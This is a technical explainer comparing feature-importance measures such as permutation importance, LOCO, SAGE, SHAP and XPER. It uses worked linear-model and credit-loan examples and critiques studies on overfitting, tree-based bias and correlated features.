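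When a joins last, the reduction is 14.5 in SAGE, which is the LOCO score, and 29 in XPER, which is the PFI score. Ewald and colleagues show that the SAGE reduction and the LOCO score agree in general if both models are the best possible and SAGE uses conditional draws. In their *Appendices to “Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance”*, Hué and colleagues prove that an XPER value always includes the feature's PFI score, divided by the number of features, plus terms for the smaller coalitions. They also show that SHAP is a special case of XPER in which the "metric" is the prediction.

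SAGE starts from the performance of a model that predicts the same value for everyone, whereas XPER starts from the performance the trained model would have if the outcomes were unrelated to the features but its predictions still varied with them. The difference is clearest for R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, which is 0 for a constant prediction at the average and negative for anything worse. Hué and colleagues simulated a linear regression with an R² of 0.5544 on test data, which XPER divided into a benchmark of −0.4761 and contributions of 0.0948 and 0.9357. When they replaced the trained model's features with random numbers, its R² was −0.4538, close to the benchmark. A model trained on random numbers had an R² of −0.0030, because training gave those numbers almost no weight.

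Hué and colleagues consider their benchmark more meaningful than SAGE's and compare it to the standard test of whether a regression explains anything. But their benchmark seems an odd baseline for R² and squared error. Nobody would keep a model with an R² of −0.48, since predicting the average would do better. SAGE's zero point is a realistic alternative for a lender without a model.

The objection doesn't apply to the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer. If ties count as half, a model with no information has an AUC of 0.5 whether it ranks people at random or gives everyone the same risk. The AUC compares pairs of people, so XPER first rewrites it as an average over individuals. Each defaulter's term depends on the share of repayers ranked lower, and each repayer's term depends on the share of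 defaulters ranked higher.

Hué and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on a yes-or-no outcome and three independent features. The first two have equal coefficients of 0.5, but the first varies slightly more, with a variance of 1.2 instead of 1. The third has no effect. They trained a probit model, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, on 700 cases and computed its AUC on 300 others. In one of 5,000 runs, the result was

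0.7775 = 0.4984 + 0.1716 + 0.1098 − 0.0023

The benchmark of 0.4984 is close to the expected 0.5. The first feature accounts for 61.5% of the remaining 0.2791, the second for 39.3% and the third for −0.8%. The gap between the first two looks too large for such a small difference in variance, which would split a linear model's R² about 55 to 45. Much of the rest of the gap is probably due to chance, since the test set has only 300 cases. The third feature's score is not zero because the fitted model gave it a small weight, 0.07, which slightly worsened the ranking of the test cases.

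Casalicchio and colleagues had already proposed a Shapley measure that removes features the same way XPER does, but they defined it for losses and for whole models. XPER extends the idea to single cases and to any metric that can be written as an average over cases.

### Training data or held-out data

All of these scores depend on which cases the analyst uses to compute them. Suppose a lender's model takes the applicant's file number as its only input, and each applicant defaults at random with probability 0.5. A flexible model can memorise who defaulted, so its squared error on the training data is 0. Shuffling the file numbers makes it predict the wrong outcome half the time, which raises the error to 0.5. File numbers don't help predict whether new applicants will default, so the error on them is 0.5 both before and after shuffling. The PFI of the file number is therefore 0.5 on the training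 data and 0 on held-out data.

The score of 0.5 correctly describes the model, whose fit to the training data depends entirely on the file number. But someone who wants to know whether file numbers help to predict defaults needs the held-out score. Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, argues that training data are enough to measure how much a fitted model relies on a feature, since overfitting doesn't change what the model does. That is right about reliance, but not about what a feature adds to accuracy, because a model can lower its training loss by memorising noise.

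LOCO can also overstate a feature's value when it is computed on training data. Removing a feature from an ordinary linear regression can never lower the training error, because the larger model could always have given that feature a weight of zero. Even a feature of pure noise will therefore almost always get a positive score, though its score on held-out data can be negative.

Comparing feature contributions on training and test data can show where a model overfits. In an invented example from Hué and colleagues, a model has an AUC of 0.90 on its training data and 0.78 on test data. One feature contributes 0.20 to the training AUC but only 0.08 to the test AUC, while the other contributions stay the same, so this feature accounts for the entire drop.

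Their appendices propose a way to diagnose why performance falls on test data. In one simulation, they forced decision trees to grow at least six levels deep, which made them overfit. The AUC fell on the test data, but each feature's percentage share of the performance stayed about the same. In another, they raised the variance of one feature from 1.3 to 3 in the test data only. The AUC fell again, but this time the feature's share rose. They conclude that a drop in AUC points to badly chosen settings if the shares stay stable, and to a change in the data if the shares change. The second half of this rule is doubtful, because in their own invented example the shares change when the model overfits one feature, without any change in the data.

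### Scores below zero

A negative score means the model did better without the feature. Often this is chance, because on a finite set of cases, shuffling a useless feature is about as likely to lower the loss slightly as to raise it.

A larger negative score can mean that a relationship has reversed since training. For a linear regression, the XPER contribution of a feature to R² is

φⱼ = 2 β̂ⱼ Cov(Y, Xⱼ) / Var(Y)

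The coefficient β̂ⱼ comes from the training data, and the covariance and variance come from the test data. If the model learned that long job tenure goes with fewer defaults, but the test data come from a later recession in which it goes with more, the coefficient and the covariance have opposite signs and the contribution is negative. PFI would also be negative, because the model would predict more accurately with scrambled job tenures than with real ones.

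SAGE can produce a negative score where PFI and XPER give zero. Ewald and colleagues describe a model that predicts f(x) = x when the outcome has nothing to do with x, and both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model's squared error is 2. Always predicting the average, 0, would have an error of only 1, so the SAGE value of x is −1. Shuffling x leaves the error at 2, so its PFI is 0, and XPER also gives 0 because the outcome is already independent of the feature. A reader who sees only the PFI score would learn that x doesn't help but not that the model's response to it doubles the error. (With marginal draws, SAGE values can also be negative because the draws pair values that never occur together.)

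Dorador treats negative permutation scores as artefacts and sets them to zero before comparing methods, whereas Hué and colleagues treat them as warnings that a feature harms performance. Setting negative scores to zero is harmless when their magnitude is no larger than the variation between shuffles. A large negative score should stay in the report, because it may be the most useful number in it.

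A feature with a positive average score can also have negative scores for many single cases. Casalicchio and colleagues trained a random forest to predict house prices in 506 areas around Boston and tested it on 166 of them. The most important feature was the share of lower-status residents, with a PFI of 32.0. But for 18 of the 166 areas, replacing this feature's value with values from the other areas lowered the error on average.

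### The choice of metric

A feature's score can be large under one metric and zero under another. Suppose a feature moves predicted default probabilities between 0.1 and 0.3, and the lender classifies anyone above 0.5 as a likely defaulter. Shuffling the feature changes no classifications, so it scores zero for accuracy, the share of correct classifications. It may still score highly for the AUC or squared error, which can change when predictions move between 0.1 and 0.3.

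Measures based on squared error also miss some relationships. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which one feature determines the average outcome and another determines only how widely outcomes scatter around it. The best prediction under squared error is the average, so the best model doesn't use the second feature, and any measure that perturbs the model's inputs gives that feature a score of zero. This could happen with a model of how much money a lender will recover from each defaulter, if some feature made the amounts less predictable without changing their average. The problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no outcome such as default, because the probability of default determines the whole distribution.

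XPER's percentage shares are identical for accuracy, sensitivity (the share of defaulters classified correctly) and specificity (the share of repayers classified correctly). This is because, for each of these metrics, the gap between the model and its benchmark is the covariance between outcomes and classifications, multiplied by a constant. Between other metrics, a feature's score can change sign. In the car-loan model that Hué and colleagues studied, the price of the car lowered sensitivity but raised precision, the share of predicted defaulters who actually default.

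A lender can also use XPER to divide its profit among the model's features. Profit here is the gain from approved loans that are repaid minus the loss from approved loans that end in default, so each feature's contribution is in dollars. Unlike the AUC, this metric reflects that approving a borrower who defaults usually costs far more than rejecting a good one. The results depend on how accurately the lender estimates those gains and losses.

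### What the scores cost

The table compares how much computation the measures need for n cases and d features. The last column gives the number of predictions for 1,000 cases and 20 features, with 10 shuffles or redraws for PFI and CFI. The SAGE figure is based on 100 random orders of the features and 50 draws of the absent values per case, and the XPER figure on a sample of 2,088 coalitions.

| Measure | Models trained | Distributions to estimate | Predictions needed | Example |
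|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | 1 | None | n × (1 + d × shuffles) | 201,000 |
| CFI | 1 | Each feature given all the others | n × (1 + d × redraws) | 201,000 |
| LOCO | d + 1 | None | n × (d + 1) | 21,000 |
| SAGE, marginal | 1 | None | n × draws × (1 + d × orders) | 100 million |
| SAGE, conditional | 1 | Absent features given the known ones, for each coalition | n × draws × (1 + d × orders) | 100 million |
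| XPER | 1 | None | n² × coalitions | 2.1 billion |

LOCO needs the fewest predictions, but it requires 21 trained models. If each takes an hour to train, that is most of a day, before any repeats. CFI and conditional SAGE need only one model of the outcome, but they also need models of the features. Modelling the features is harder for conditional SAGE, because it must draw many absent features together in a way that fits the known ones, whereas CFI draws one feature at a time.

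XPER's figure is so large because the method fills in each case's absent features with the values from every case in the test set. Sampling the coalitions keeps the figure from being larger. Hué and colleagues adapted KernelSHAP to do this and recommend sampling 2,048 coalitions plus two more for each feature. In a simulation with 20 features and 2,000 test cases, the estimated shares differed from the true ones by 3.5% on average, and the computation took less than five minutes. But all 20 features were equally important, and an error that is small relative to a twentieth of the performance could be large relative to a feature's share of a thousandth.

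Dorador proposes to reduce the computation permutation importance requires by replacing the random shuffles with one fixed rearrangement. The method sorts a feature's values and moves each one halfway down the list, with those in the bottom half wrapping around to the top. With six borrowers ranked by income, the first gets the income of the fourth, the second that of the fifth, and so on. Dorador proves that no other rearrangement guarantees every value a larger move, if distance is measured around a circle. The scores don't depend on a random seed, so an auditor who repeats the calculation will get the same ones.

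Dorador tested the method in 192 simulated settings, using linear and logistic regressions whose coefficients served as the right answers. The scores had an average correlation of 0.95 to 0.96 with those answers, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for ten random shuffles, and took between a quarter and a seventh of the time to compute. However, the two methods also used different scores. Dorador's contribution-based score is the change in the predictions, while the random shuffles were scored by the rise in loss. Noise in the outcomes makes the rise in loss more variable, and the coefficients used as the right answers also describe only the predictions. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the score rather than the rearrangement.

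Compared with a random shuffle, the fixed rearrangement also raises the scores of common yes-or-no features more than those of rare ones. If half the cases have a = 1, moving every value halfway down the list flips all of them, whereas a random shuffle changes only half. In the worked example, the loss would rise by 58 instead of 29. For a feature that is 1 in only 10% of cases, the rearrangement changes 20% of the values and a random shuffle 18%, so the two scores are nearly the same. For yes-or-no features, the all-pairs method of Fisher, Rudin and Dominici avoids both this distortion and the randomness of shuffling. It takes little computation, because the model makes only two predictions per case, one for each value of the feature, which are weighted by how common the values are.

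## What does it mean when a feature moves predictions but does not reduce errors?

It usually means that the model responds to the feature more strongly than the outcome does. In a linear model with independent features, the main measures reduce to short formulas that show this exactly.

Suppose a lender predicts how much money it will recover from each defaulted loan, in thousands of dollars above or below the average. The features are independent of one another, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Two numbers then determine a feature's scores:

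- b is the model's coefficient for the feature, which comes from the training data.
- c is the covariance between the feature and the outcome on held-out data. With features like these, c is also the coefficient that would give the lowest squared error on those data.

### The gap in a linear model

A feature X adds bX to the prediction. This term has a variance of b², which is the feature's contribution to the variance of the predictions. The feature's SHAP value in each case is b times the value of X. If X has a normal distribution and b is positive, the mean absolute SHAP value is √(2/π)b, or about 0.80b. None of these numbers depends on the held-out outcomes.

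The performance-based scores do. Let R be the outcome minus the other features' terms. The other features are independent of X, so the covariance between R and X is still c. The model's loss is therefore

E[(R − bX)²] = E[R²] − 2bc + b²

Each performance-based measure changes the term bX in its own way:

- PFI shuffles X. The shuffled values have no relation to R, so −2bc disappears but b² stays. The loss rises by 2bc.
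- SAGE replaces X with its average, 0, so −2bc and b² both disappear. The loss rises by 2bc − b². The rise is the same whichever other features are known, so averaging over orders changes nothing.
- LOCO retrains the model without X. If the coefficients were the best possible both before and after, b would equal c and the loss would rise by c².

The value c² is the most that the feature could add with the right coefficient. In practice, LOCO would not give exactly this value. If the features are uncorrelated in the training data, deleting one column from an ordinary regression leaves the other coefficients unchanged, so the LOCO score equals the SAGE score. XPER gives 2bc here, the same as PFI, as Hué and colleagues show for squared error.

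The table applies the formulas to four features.

| Feature | b | c | Mean absolute SHAP | Variance, b² | PFI, 2bc | SAGE, 2bc − b² | Ideal LOCO, c² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sound) | 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| File number (pure noise) | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Age (overweighted) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.09 |
| Job tenure (underweighted) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

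Mean absolute SHAP ranks job tenure last, below the file number, while all three performance-based measures rank job tenure second and the file number last. The difference matters when simplifying the model. If the noise that no feature can explain has a variance of 4, the model's loss is 5.74. Dropping job tenure raises the loss to 6.49, whereas dropping both the file number and age lowers it to 4.34.

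The variance contributed and the SAGE score differ by 2b(b − c). For a feature that the model uses, the two agree only when b = c, so the gap measures how far the model's reliance on the feature is from what the data justify. The ideal LOCO score exceeds the SAGE score by (b − c)², which is the part of the model's loss that comes from having the wrong coefficient. Across the four features, this avoidable loss totals 0 + 1 + 0.49 + 0.25 = 1.74, the difference between the model's loss of 5.74 and the unavoidable loss of 4.

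When b is positive, the SAGE score is negative if c is less than half of b, whereas PFI is positive whenever c is above 0. For age, c is between 0 and half of b. Its PFI is 0.6 because borrowers' real ages give better predictions than shuffled ones, but its SAGE score is −0.4 because using the average age for everyone would give better predictions still. An analyst would keep age as it is based on PFI alone, but might delete it based on SAGE alone. The best fix is to cut its coefficient from 1 to 0.3, which lowers the loss by 0.49, compared with 0.40 for deletion.

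Coefficients like those of age and the file number are typical of small training sets, where chance patterns push b away from its proper value. Underweighting often occurs because many algorithms penalise large coefficients to prevent overfitting, and the penalty also shrinks coefficients that should be large.

None of this shows up in scores computed on the training data, because an ordinary regression on uncorrelated features sets each b equal to the feature's covariance with the outcome in those data. Every feature that moves predictions therefore also appears to reduce errors there. The file number would have a PFI of 2 and a SAGE score of 1.

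The same algebra works for curved effects, as long as the model adds up a separate function of each feature and the features are independent. The variance of the feature's SHAP values replaces b², and their covariance with the outcome replaces bc. If a model is roughly additive, an analyst can easily check a feature by fitting a straight line that predicts the held-out outcomes from that feature's SHAP values. In the linear model, the slope is c/b. A slope near 1 means the model's response to the feature is about right on average, and a slope near 0 means the model responds to noise. The model overweights the feature if the slope is between 0 and 1 and underweights it if the slope is above 1. The slope is 0.3 for age and 2 for job tenure.

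### The same gap in a single case

Hué and colleagues derive a formula that links the two kinds of score for one case. For a model with a single feature, squared error and predictions that average 0, it is

XPER value = 2 × error × SHAP value + (SHAP value)² + variance of the predictions

The error is the outcome minus the prediction. Suppose the predictions have a variance of 1 and the feature raises one prediction by 2, so its SHAP value is 2 whatever the outcome. If the outcome is 3, the error is 1 and the XPER value is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. If the outcome is −1, the error is −3 and the XPER value is −12 + 4 + 1 = −7.

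Something similar happens in their credit model, where long job tenure tends to lower the predicted risk of default. This improves the model's ranking of borrowers who repay and worsens its ranking of those who default.

### Shares of performance in car loans

The credit model is also the main test of XPER on real data. Hué and colleagues drew a sample of 7,440 car loans from an international bank's records, chosen so that exactly 20% ended in default. They trained a boosted-tree model with ten features on 70% of the loans. Its AUC was 0.897 on the training loans and 0.752 on the remaining 30%.

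The funding amount (the sum borrowed) accounted for about 40% of the model's gain in AUC over random ranking, but only 28% of the total mean absolute SHAP value. The car's price had a share of the SHAP total more than twice its share of the AUC gain. Job tenure accounted for another 18% of the gain, and the down payment contributed almost nothing to it.

Some of the gap is arithmetic, so it doesn't prove that the model underweights the funding amount and overweights the price. In the linear model, mean absolute SHAP grows in proportion to b, whereas a sound feature's PFI grows with b². Two sound features with coefficients of 2 and 1 therefore have 67% and 33% of the SHAP total but 80% and 20% of the PFI total. The AUC doesn't follow this rule exactly, but a dominant feature may still get a larger share of the performance than of the SHAP values without any fault in the model. It would have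 been fairer to compare performance with shares of the variance of the predictions.

The figures for price and funding amount are also hard to separate. The average car cost about €12,900, the average loan was about €11,500, and only 9% of borrowers made a large down payment, so the two features must be closely related. The test set contained only about 450 defaults, and the comparison has no margins of error. Hué and colleagues conclude only that SHAP and XPER can give different results for a realistic model, and the comparison does show that.

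To improve the model, they then sorted the training borrowers into two groups by the similarity of their individual XPER values and trained a separate model for each group. Car price accounted for roughly 20% of the gain in AUC in one group and −20% in the other, so a feature that seemed useful overall lowered the AUC in one group. With the two models, the AUC on the test loans rose from 0.752 to 0.912. Grouping borrowers by their features instead gave an AUC of 0.744.

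The figure of 0.912 is a large improvement, but it may owe much to information that a lender wouldn't have in practice. An individual XPER value depends on whether the borrower defaulted, so groups based on these values partly separate borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. The default rates in the two groups were 52% and 13%. Hué and colleagues write that they assigned the test borrowers to groups with the rule from the training data. If that rule uses XPER values, applying it requires knowing whether the test borrowers defaulted, which a lender can't know when someone applies for a loan.

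Their rule for diagnosing overfitting, that stable feature shares indicate badly chosen settings, is also less general than it looks. They based it on a simulation with deep trees and only three features, all informative, with equal coefficients and nearly equal variances, so nothing made the trees overfit one feature more than another. If the data had also included a file number, deep trees would have split on it too, and its share would probably have been positive on the training data and close to zero on the test data. Stable shares therefore show only that the overfitting is spread evenly across the features.

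In the other simulation, one feature's variance rose in the test data. Hué and colleagues compared the test AUC with the training AUC, so some of the drop may be ordinary overfitting. A second test set without the shift would have separated the effect of overfitting from that of the shift.

### Why trees give credit to noise

Tree-based models widen the gap between how much a feature moves predictions and how much it reduces errors, because a deep tree can respond strongly to a feature unrelated to the outcome. The problem is oldest and worst in the mean decrease in impurity (the impurity score), the importance score that most random-forest software reports by default.

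The impurity score measures how much a feature's splits reduce the variance of the outcomes as the trees grow. When the algorithm splits a group of training cases in two, the outcomes usually vary less within the two parts than in the whole group. The software credits this reduction, weighted by the number of cases in the group, to the feature that defined the split. It adds up each feature's credits over a tree and averages the totals over all the trees.

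Even a meaningless split can't increase the average variance within the parts, so a feature's credit never goes down as the tree grows. In *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that in the extreme case where every feature is noise and the tree keeps splitting until each leaf is pure, the features' scores add up to the entire variance of the outcomes in the training data.

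They also prove a limit on the damage. For trees with a depth of at most d and at least m training cases in each leaf, the expected total score of the noise features is at most

C × d × log(np) / m

Here n is the number of cases, p the number of features, and C a constant. The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of the informative ones. The limit is highest for deep trees with small leaves, which random forests usually use. Raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 50 divides the limit by at least 50.

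The number of cases appears in the formula because each additional distinct value of a numerical feature adds a possible place to split. A yes-or-no feature offers one split, whereas a file number that differs for each of 1,000 borrowers offers 999. With so many possible splits, the algorithm is likely to find one that fits the training outcomes by luck. For features with only a few categories, the limit does not depend on the number of cases.

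Li and colleagues also showed that a feature's impurity score equals the covariance, over the tree's training cases, between the outcome and the feature's Saabas values. These older contribution scores credit each change in the average prediction along a branch to the feature used in that split. In the linear model, the corresponding quantity is bc, or half of PFI. The impurity score is therefore a performance-based measure, but it is computed on the wrong data, the training data. The splits were chosen to fit the training outcomes, so even a noise feature's contributions covary positively with those outcomes.

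To correct this, Li and colleagues compute the same covariance on each tree's out-of-bag cases, which are those left out of its random training sample. In these cases, a noise feature's contributions have no systematic relation to the outcome. Recomputing the reduction in variance at each split on out-of-bag cases isn't enough, because that reduction can't be negative on any data.

In the car-loan model, the average gain reported by boosted-tree software ranked a recent credit event first among the ten features, whereas XPER ranked it ninth. Only 2.2% of the borrowers had such an event. Average gain is calculated over only the splits that use a feature, so a feature can rank first by being very effective in a few splits, even if it affects few borrowers.

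### SHAP and the passenger number

Noise features can also receive sizeable SHAP values, for a related reason. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from each passenger's age, sex, ticket class and ID number in the dataset. The ID number should be irrelevant, but its impurity and SHAP scores were sizeable, while its permutation importance was almost zero.

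Computing the SHAP values on out-of-bag cases didn't solve the problem, because the calculation still didn't use the outcomes. In the linear model, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0.80 times b on any data with the same distribution of features. Held-out data can reveal that a response is useless only if the score compares the response with the outcomes. When Loecher multiplied each out-of-bag SHAP value by the outcome before averaging, the ID number's score disappeared. The average of these products estimates bc instead of the size of b.

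Three years later, Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, proposed a correction called shrunken SHAP, which works on individual predictions too:

1. Split the data into two halves and train a separate forest on each.
2. For every case in one half, compute SHAP values twice, once with the forest that trained on the case and once with the other forest.
3. For each feature, fit a straight line through zero that predicts the second set of values from the first.
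4. Multiply the feature's SHAP values by the slope of the line.

The slope is large when a feature is informative, because both forests respond to it similarly, and close to zero when it is noise, because each forest has fitted different chance patterns. In a simulation with one informative feature among five, the first set of values explained 91% of the variation in the second for the informative feature and at most 5% for the others. A single-forest version compares SHAP values on each tree's training cases with those on its out-of-bag cases.

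For one Titanic passenger, the ID number ranked second in importance under the original SHAP values, and ticket class ranked a distant fourth. Shrinking the values reduced the ID number's contribution to almost nothing. Loecher rescales the shrunken values so that they still add up to the prediction.

Loecher describes the method as suitable for any model, but it depends on the noise taking a different shape in each half of the data. A linear model has only one coefficient per feature, so the slope is the ratio of the two halves' coefficients. Multiplying by it replaces one half's coefficient with the other's, so on average the method would not shrink a noise feature's score.

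In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep the trees as they are and calculate how much the SHAP values could change if the training data had included a few more cases with unknown outcomes. In a leaf with one training case, a defaulter, the predicted probability of default is 1, and two extra cases could lower it to 1/3. In a leaf with 60 defaulters among 100 cases, two extra cases could move it only between 0.588 and 0.608. To find the lowest and highest SHAP values a feature could have for each case, the method places the extra cases wherever they would change the value most. The feature's cautious score is the smallest absolute value within each interval, averaged over all cases.

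Splits on noise tend to produce small leaves, so the intervals for noise features are wide and often come close to zero. When Zhu and colleagues retrained random forests on resampled data from four real datasets, features with wider intervals also tended to have SHAP values that varied more, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92. But calculating the cautious score doesn't involve comparing the model's response with new outcomes, so the score would not screen out a feature that fits noise in large leaves.

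### Do the corrections work?

All three groups ran nearly the same simulation. It has 50 features with 2 to 51 distinct values each. Only five features affect the yes-or-no outcome, and these are chosen from the ten with the fewest values. This is close to the worst case for tree-based scores because the noise features offer the most places to split. The table shows how often an informative feature outscored a noise feature, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

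| Score | Li and colleagues, leaves of 1 or more | Li and colleagues, leaves of 100 or more | Loecher | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity score | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.10 | – |
| Impurity score, out-of-bag covariance | 0.76 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.65 | – |
| SHAP | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP, out-of-bag cases only | – | – | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Shrunken SHAP | – | – | 0.89 | 0.79 |
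| Interval SHAP, cautious score | – | – | – | 0.83 |

The impurity score is worse than guessing when the leaves are small, and using the out-of-bag covariance largely fixes this. The evidence that correcting SHAP helps is weaker. Shrinking the SHAP values raises the figure from 0.66 to 0.89 in Loecher's results but lowers it from 0.82 to 0.79 in the results of Zhu and colleagues. They averaged only five repetitions, compared with Loecher's 100, so their small differences may be due to chance.

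The large difference in plain SHAP, 0.66 against 0.82, probably comes from differences between the forests. Loecher's trees could have leaves with a single case, whereas Zhu and colleagues generally required at least 5, 10 or 20 cases per leaf. Larger leaves also helped SHAP in the simulation by Li and colleagues. A user worried about noise features could therefore start by growing shallower trees, which makes the model itself rely less on noise instead of changing only its attributions.

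Permutation importance gives noise features a score of about zero, but it still does surprisingly badly in Li and colleagues' simulation. They attribute this to the simulation's weak signal. The model was not very accurate, so shuffling an informative feature had only slightly more effect than shuffling a noise feature. Permutation importance improved when they strengthened the signal.

Whether shrunken SHAP is a correction depends on the question. Loecher acknowledges that the "bias" is a true effect if the aim is to understand the model, because the forest did use the ID number to predict the Titanic passenger's chance of survival. If a lender's forest had moved an applicant's risk score because of her file number, she would have good reason to want to know, but shrunken SHAP would hide this from her and attribute that part of the prediction to her other features. Shrinking is reasonable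 for finding out which features are related to the outcome, but the original values are more accurate for explaining a decision, and the ID number's high score is a reason to fix the model.

### Prediction contribution and error contribution

In KDnuggets' *Your Features Are Important?*, Samuele Mazzanti offers a simpler way to detect harmful features. He calls a feature's mean absolute SHAP value its "prediction contribution". To get its "error contribution", he subtracts the feature's SHAP value from each prediction and compares the absolute errors before and after. A positive score means the predictions would have been better without the feature's SHAP values.

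For the linear model with squared errors, the error contribution is b² − 2bc, which is the SAGE score with its sign reversed. It would be 1 for the file number, 0.4 for age, −0.75 for job tenure and −4 for income, so it would correctly mark the file number and age as harmful. It also takes very little computation once the SHAP values are available.

Mazzanti compared how much each feature moved predictions with how much it reduced errors, using a model that predicts the return on gold over the next 22 days from 120 past returns on various assets. Mazzanti split the rows at random into training, validation and test sets of equal size. On the training set, the features that moved the predictions most also reduced the errors most. On the validation set, some features increased the error. For example, the previous day's return on a US bond fund moved the predictions by 0.092 percentage points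 on average and increased the error by 0.013 points.

He then removed features one at a time and retrained the model. In one series, he always dropped the feature with the smallest prediction contribution, and in the other, the one with the largest error contribution. From each series, he chose the model with the lowest error on the validation set. The model from the first series had 19 features and a mean absolute error of 2.04 on the test set. The model from the second had 17 features and an error of 1.94, about 5% lower.

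The random split makes this result hard to trust. Each outcome covers 22 days, so the outcomes for two consecutive days share 21 of them. Most test rows will have close neighbours in the training set with nearly the same outcome. A model can score well by identifying which period a row comes from, which would not help it predict gold returns next year. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones would have avoided the problem.

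The overlap may also explain why the most harmful features were all returns from one day before, while almost all the most helpful ones had a lag of 22 days. Mazzanti infers that recent returns are prone to overfitting and older ones generalise better. But if the features with a 22-day lag are returns over the preceding 22 days, as their names suggest, they change slowly and identify the period well, whereas one-day returns fluctuate too much to do so. The error contributions would then reflect how well each feature helps the model to exploit the split.

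The score itself is also problematic because Mazzanti presents the prediction minus a feature's SHAP value as the prediction the model would make without that feature, which is generally wrong when features interact. In the coin-toss example f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, subtracting a's SHAP value of 4.25 from the prediction of 22 leaves 17.75, whereas the best model trained without a would predict 17. The results differ because SHAP assigns part of the interaction to b.

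A retrained model can also change how it uses the remaining features, and subtraction doesn't account for that. Mazzanti retrained after each removal, so the test errors of 1.94 and 2.04 were actually measured on that split. Mazzanti used the error contribution only to choose which feature to drop next, which is sensible if the final comparison uses truly new data.

### Other reasons for a gap

A feature can also move predictions without appearing to reduce errors even when its coefficient is right. The simplest reason is a small held-out sample. In the loan-recovery example, if the features and the noise are normally distributed, the PFI of age estimated from 100 loans has a standard error of about 0.47. The true score is 0.6, so the estimate could easily be zero. With 1,000 loans, the standard error falls to 0.15. The mean absolute SHAP value of age, 0.80, has a standard error of only 0.06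 even with 100 loans, because noise in the outcomes doesn't affect it. A sample can therefore be large enough to measure how much a feature moves predictions but too small to show whether it reduces errors. The imprecision of PFI in small samples is probably much of the reason permutation importance did so badly in the simulations with weak signals.

The choice of metric can also make a useful feature look unimportant. Cornell, Doorsamy and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted decision trees in the era of new physics*, trained boosted trees to search simulated collisions for smuons, hypothetical partners of the muon. Ordinary background events far outnumber smuon events in such data, so a model can reach high accuracy by classifying everything as background. Shuffling a feature that helps to find smuons might therefore barely change accuracy, however strongly the feature affects the predicted probabilities.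 Cornell and colleagues favour the F-score, which doesn't reward a model for correctly classifying background events.

The value of c can also fall after training while b stays the same. SHAP values on new loans then look normal as long as the feature keeps the same distribution.

Finally, the formulas assume independent features. If income and job tenure rise together, a model can split its response between them in many ways with almost the same accuracy. The covariance c then includes some of the other feature's effect, so it is no longer the best coefficient for the feature.

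## What do the measures report when features are correlated?

When two features carry some of the same information, a measure can attribute the shared part to one of them, to both or to neither, and a single pair of features can show all three outcomes.

Suppose the lender's records on defaulted loans contain only each borrower's income and rent. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The amount recovered equals income plus random noise, and the lender's model is f = income. Rent affects neither the model nor the outcome, but it predicts income well. Among borrowers whose rent is r, income has a mean of 0.8r and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

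### Scores for a correlated pair

For a borrower whose income and rent are both 1, the model predicts 1, while the average prediction is 0. With marginal draws, SHAP fills in a missing income without regard to the rent, so knowing only the rent leaves the expected prediction at 0. Income adds 1 whether it is added first or second, and rent adds nothing, so income scores 1 and rent scores 0.

With conditional draws, knowing only the rent raises the expected prediction to 0.8. Income adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, which averages 0.6. Rent adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages 0.4.

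The performance-based scores for income come from three different replacements:

- PFI gives each borrower the income of a random borrower. The difference between two independent values, each with a variance of 1, has a variance of 2, so the squared error rises by 2.
- CFI gives each borrower the income of someone with the same rent. The real and redrawn incomes both vary around 0.8r with a variance of 0.36, so the error rises by 0.72.
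- LOCO retrains the model on rent alone. The new model predicts 0.8r, and the error rises by the variance that rent leaves unexplained, 0.36.

Rent scores 0 on all three. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) proves that CFI is twice LOCO under squared error if the models are the best possible.

SAGE values again depend on whether the draws are marginal or conditional. With marginal draws, income gets the whole reduction in loss, which is 1. With conditional draws, rent reduces the loss by 0.64 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second. Rent's score is the average, 0.32, and income gets the remaining 0.68.

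| Measure | Income | Rent | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP at (1, 1), marginal | 1 | 0 | Which inputs does the model respond to? |
| SHAP at (1, 1), conditional | 0.6 | 0.4 | How much does each fact help someone guess the prediction? |
| PFI | 2 | 0 | How much worse is the model with a random borrower's value? |
| CFI | 0.72 | 0 | How much worse is it with the value of a borrower who is otherwise alike? |
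| LOCO | 0.36 | 0 | How much accuracy would the lender lose by not collecting the feature? |
| SAGE, marginal | 1 | 0 | How much of the model's accuracy comes through each input? |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.68 | 0.32 | How much of it could each feature supply, alone or after the other? |

*MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) splits PFI into three parts, which for income are 0.36 + 1 + 0.64 = 2. The first part, 0.36, is the LOCO score. The second, 1, is the variance of the predictions when incomes vary freely at a fixed rent. The third, 0.64, measures how far shuffling shifts the average prediction for borrowers with a given rent r, from 0.8r to 0. This third part is zero when the features are independent, and Bénard and colleagues find no clear meaning for it.

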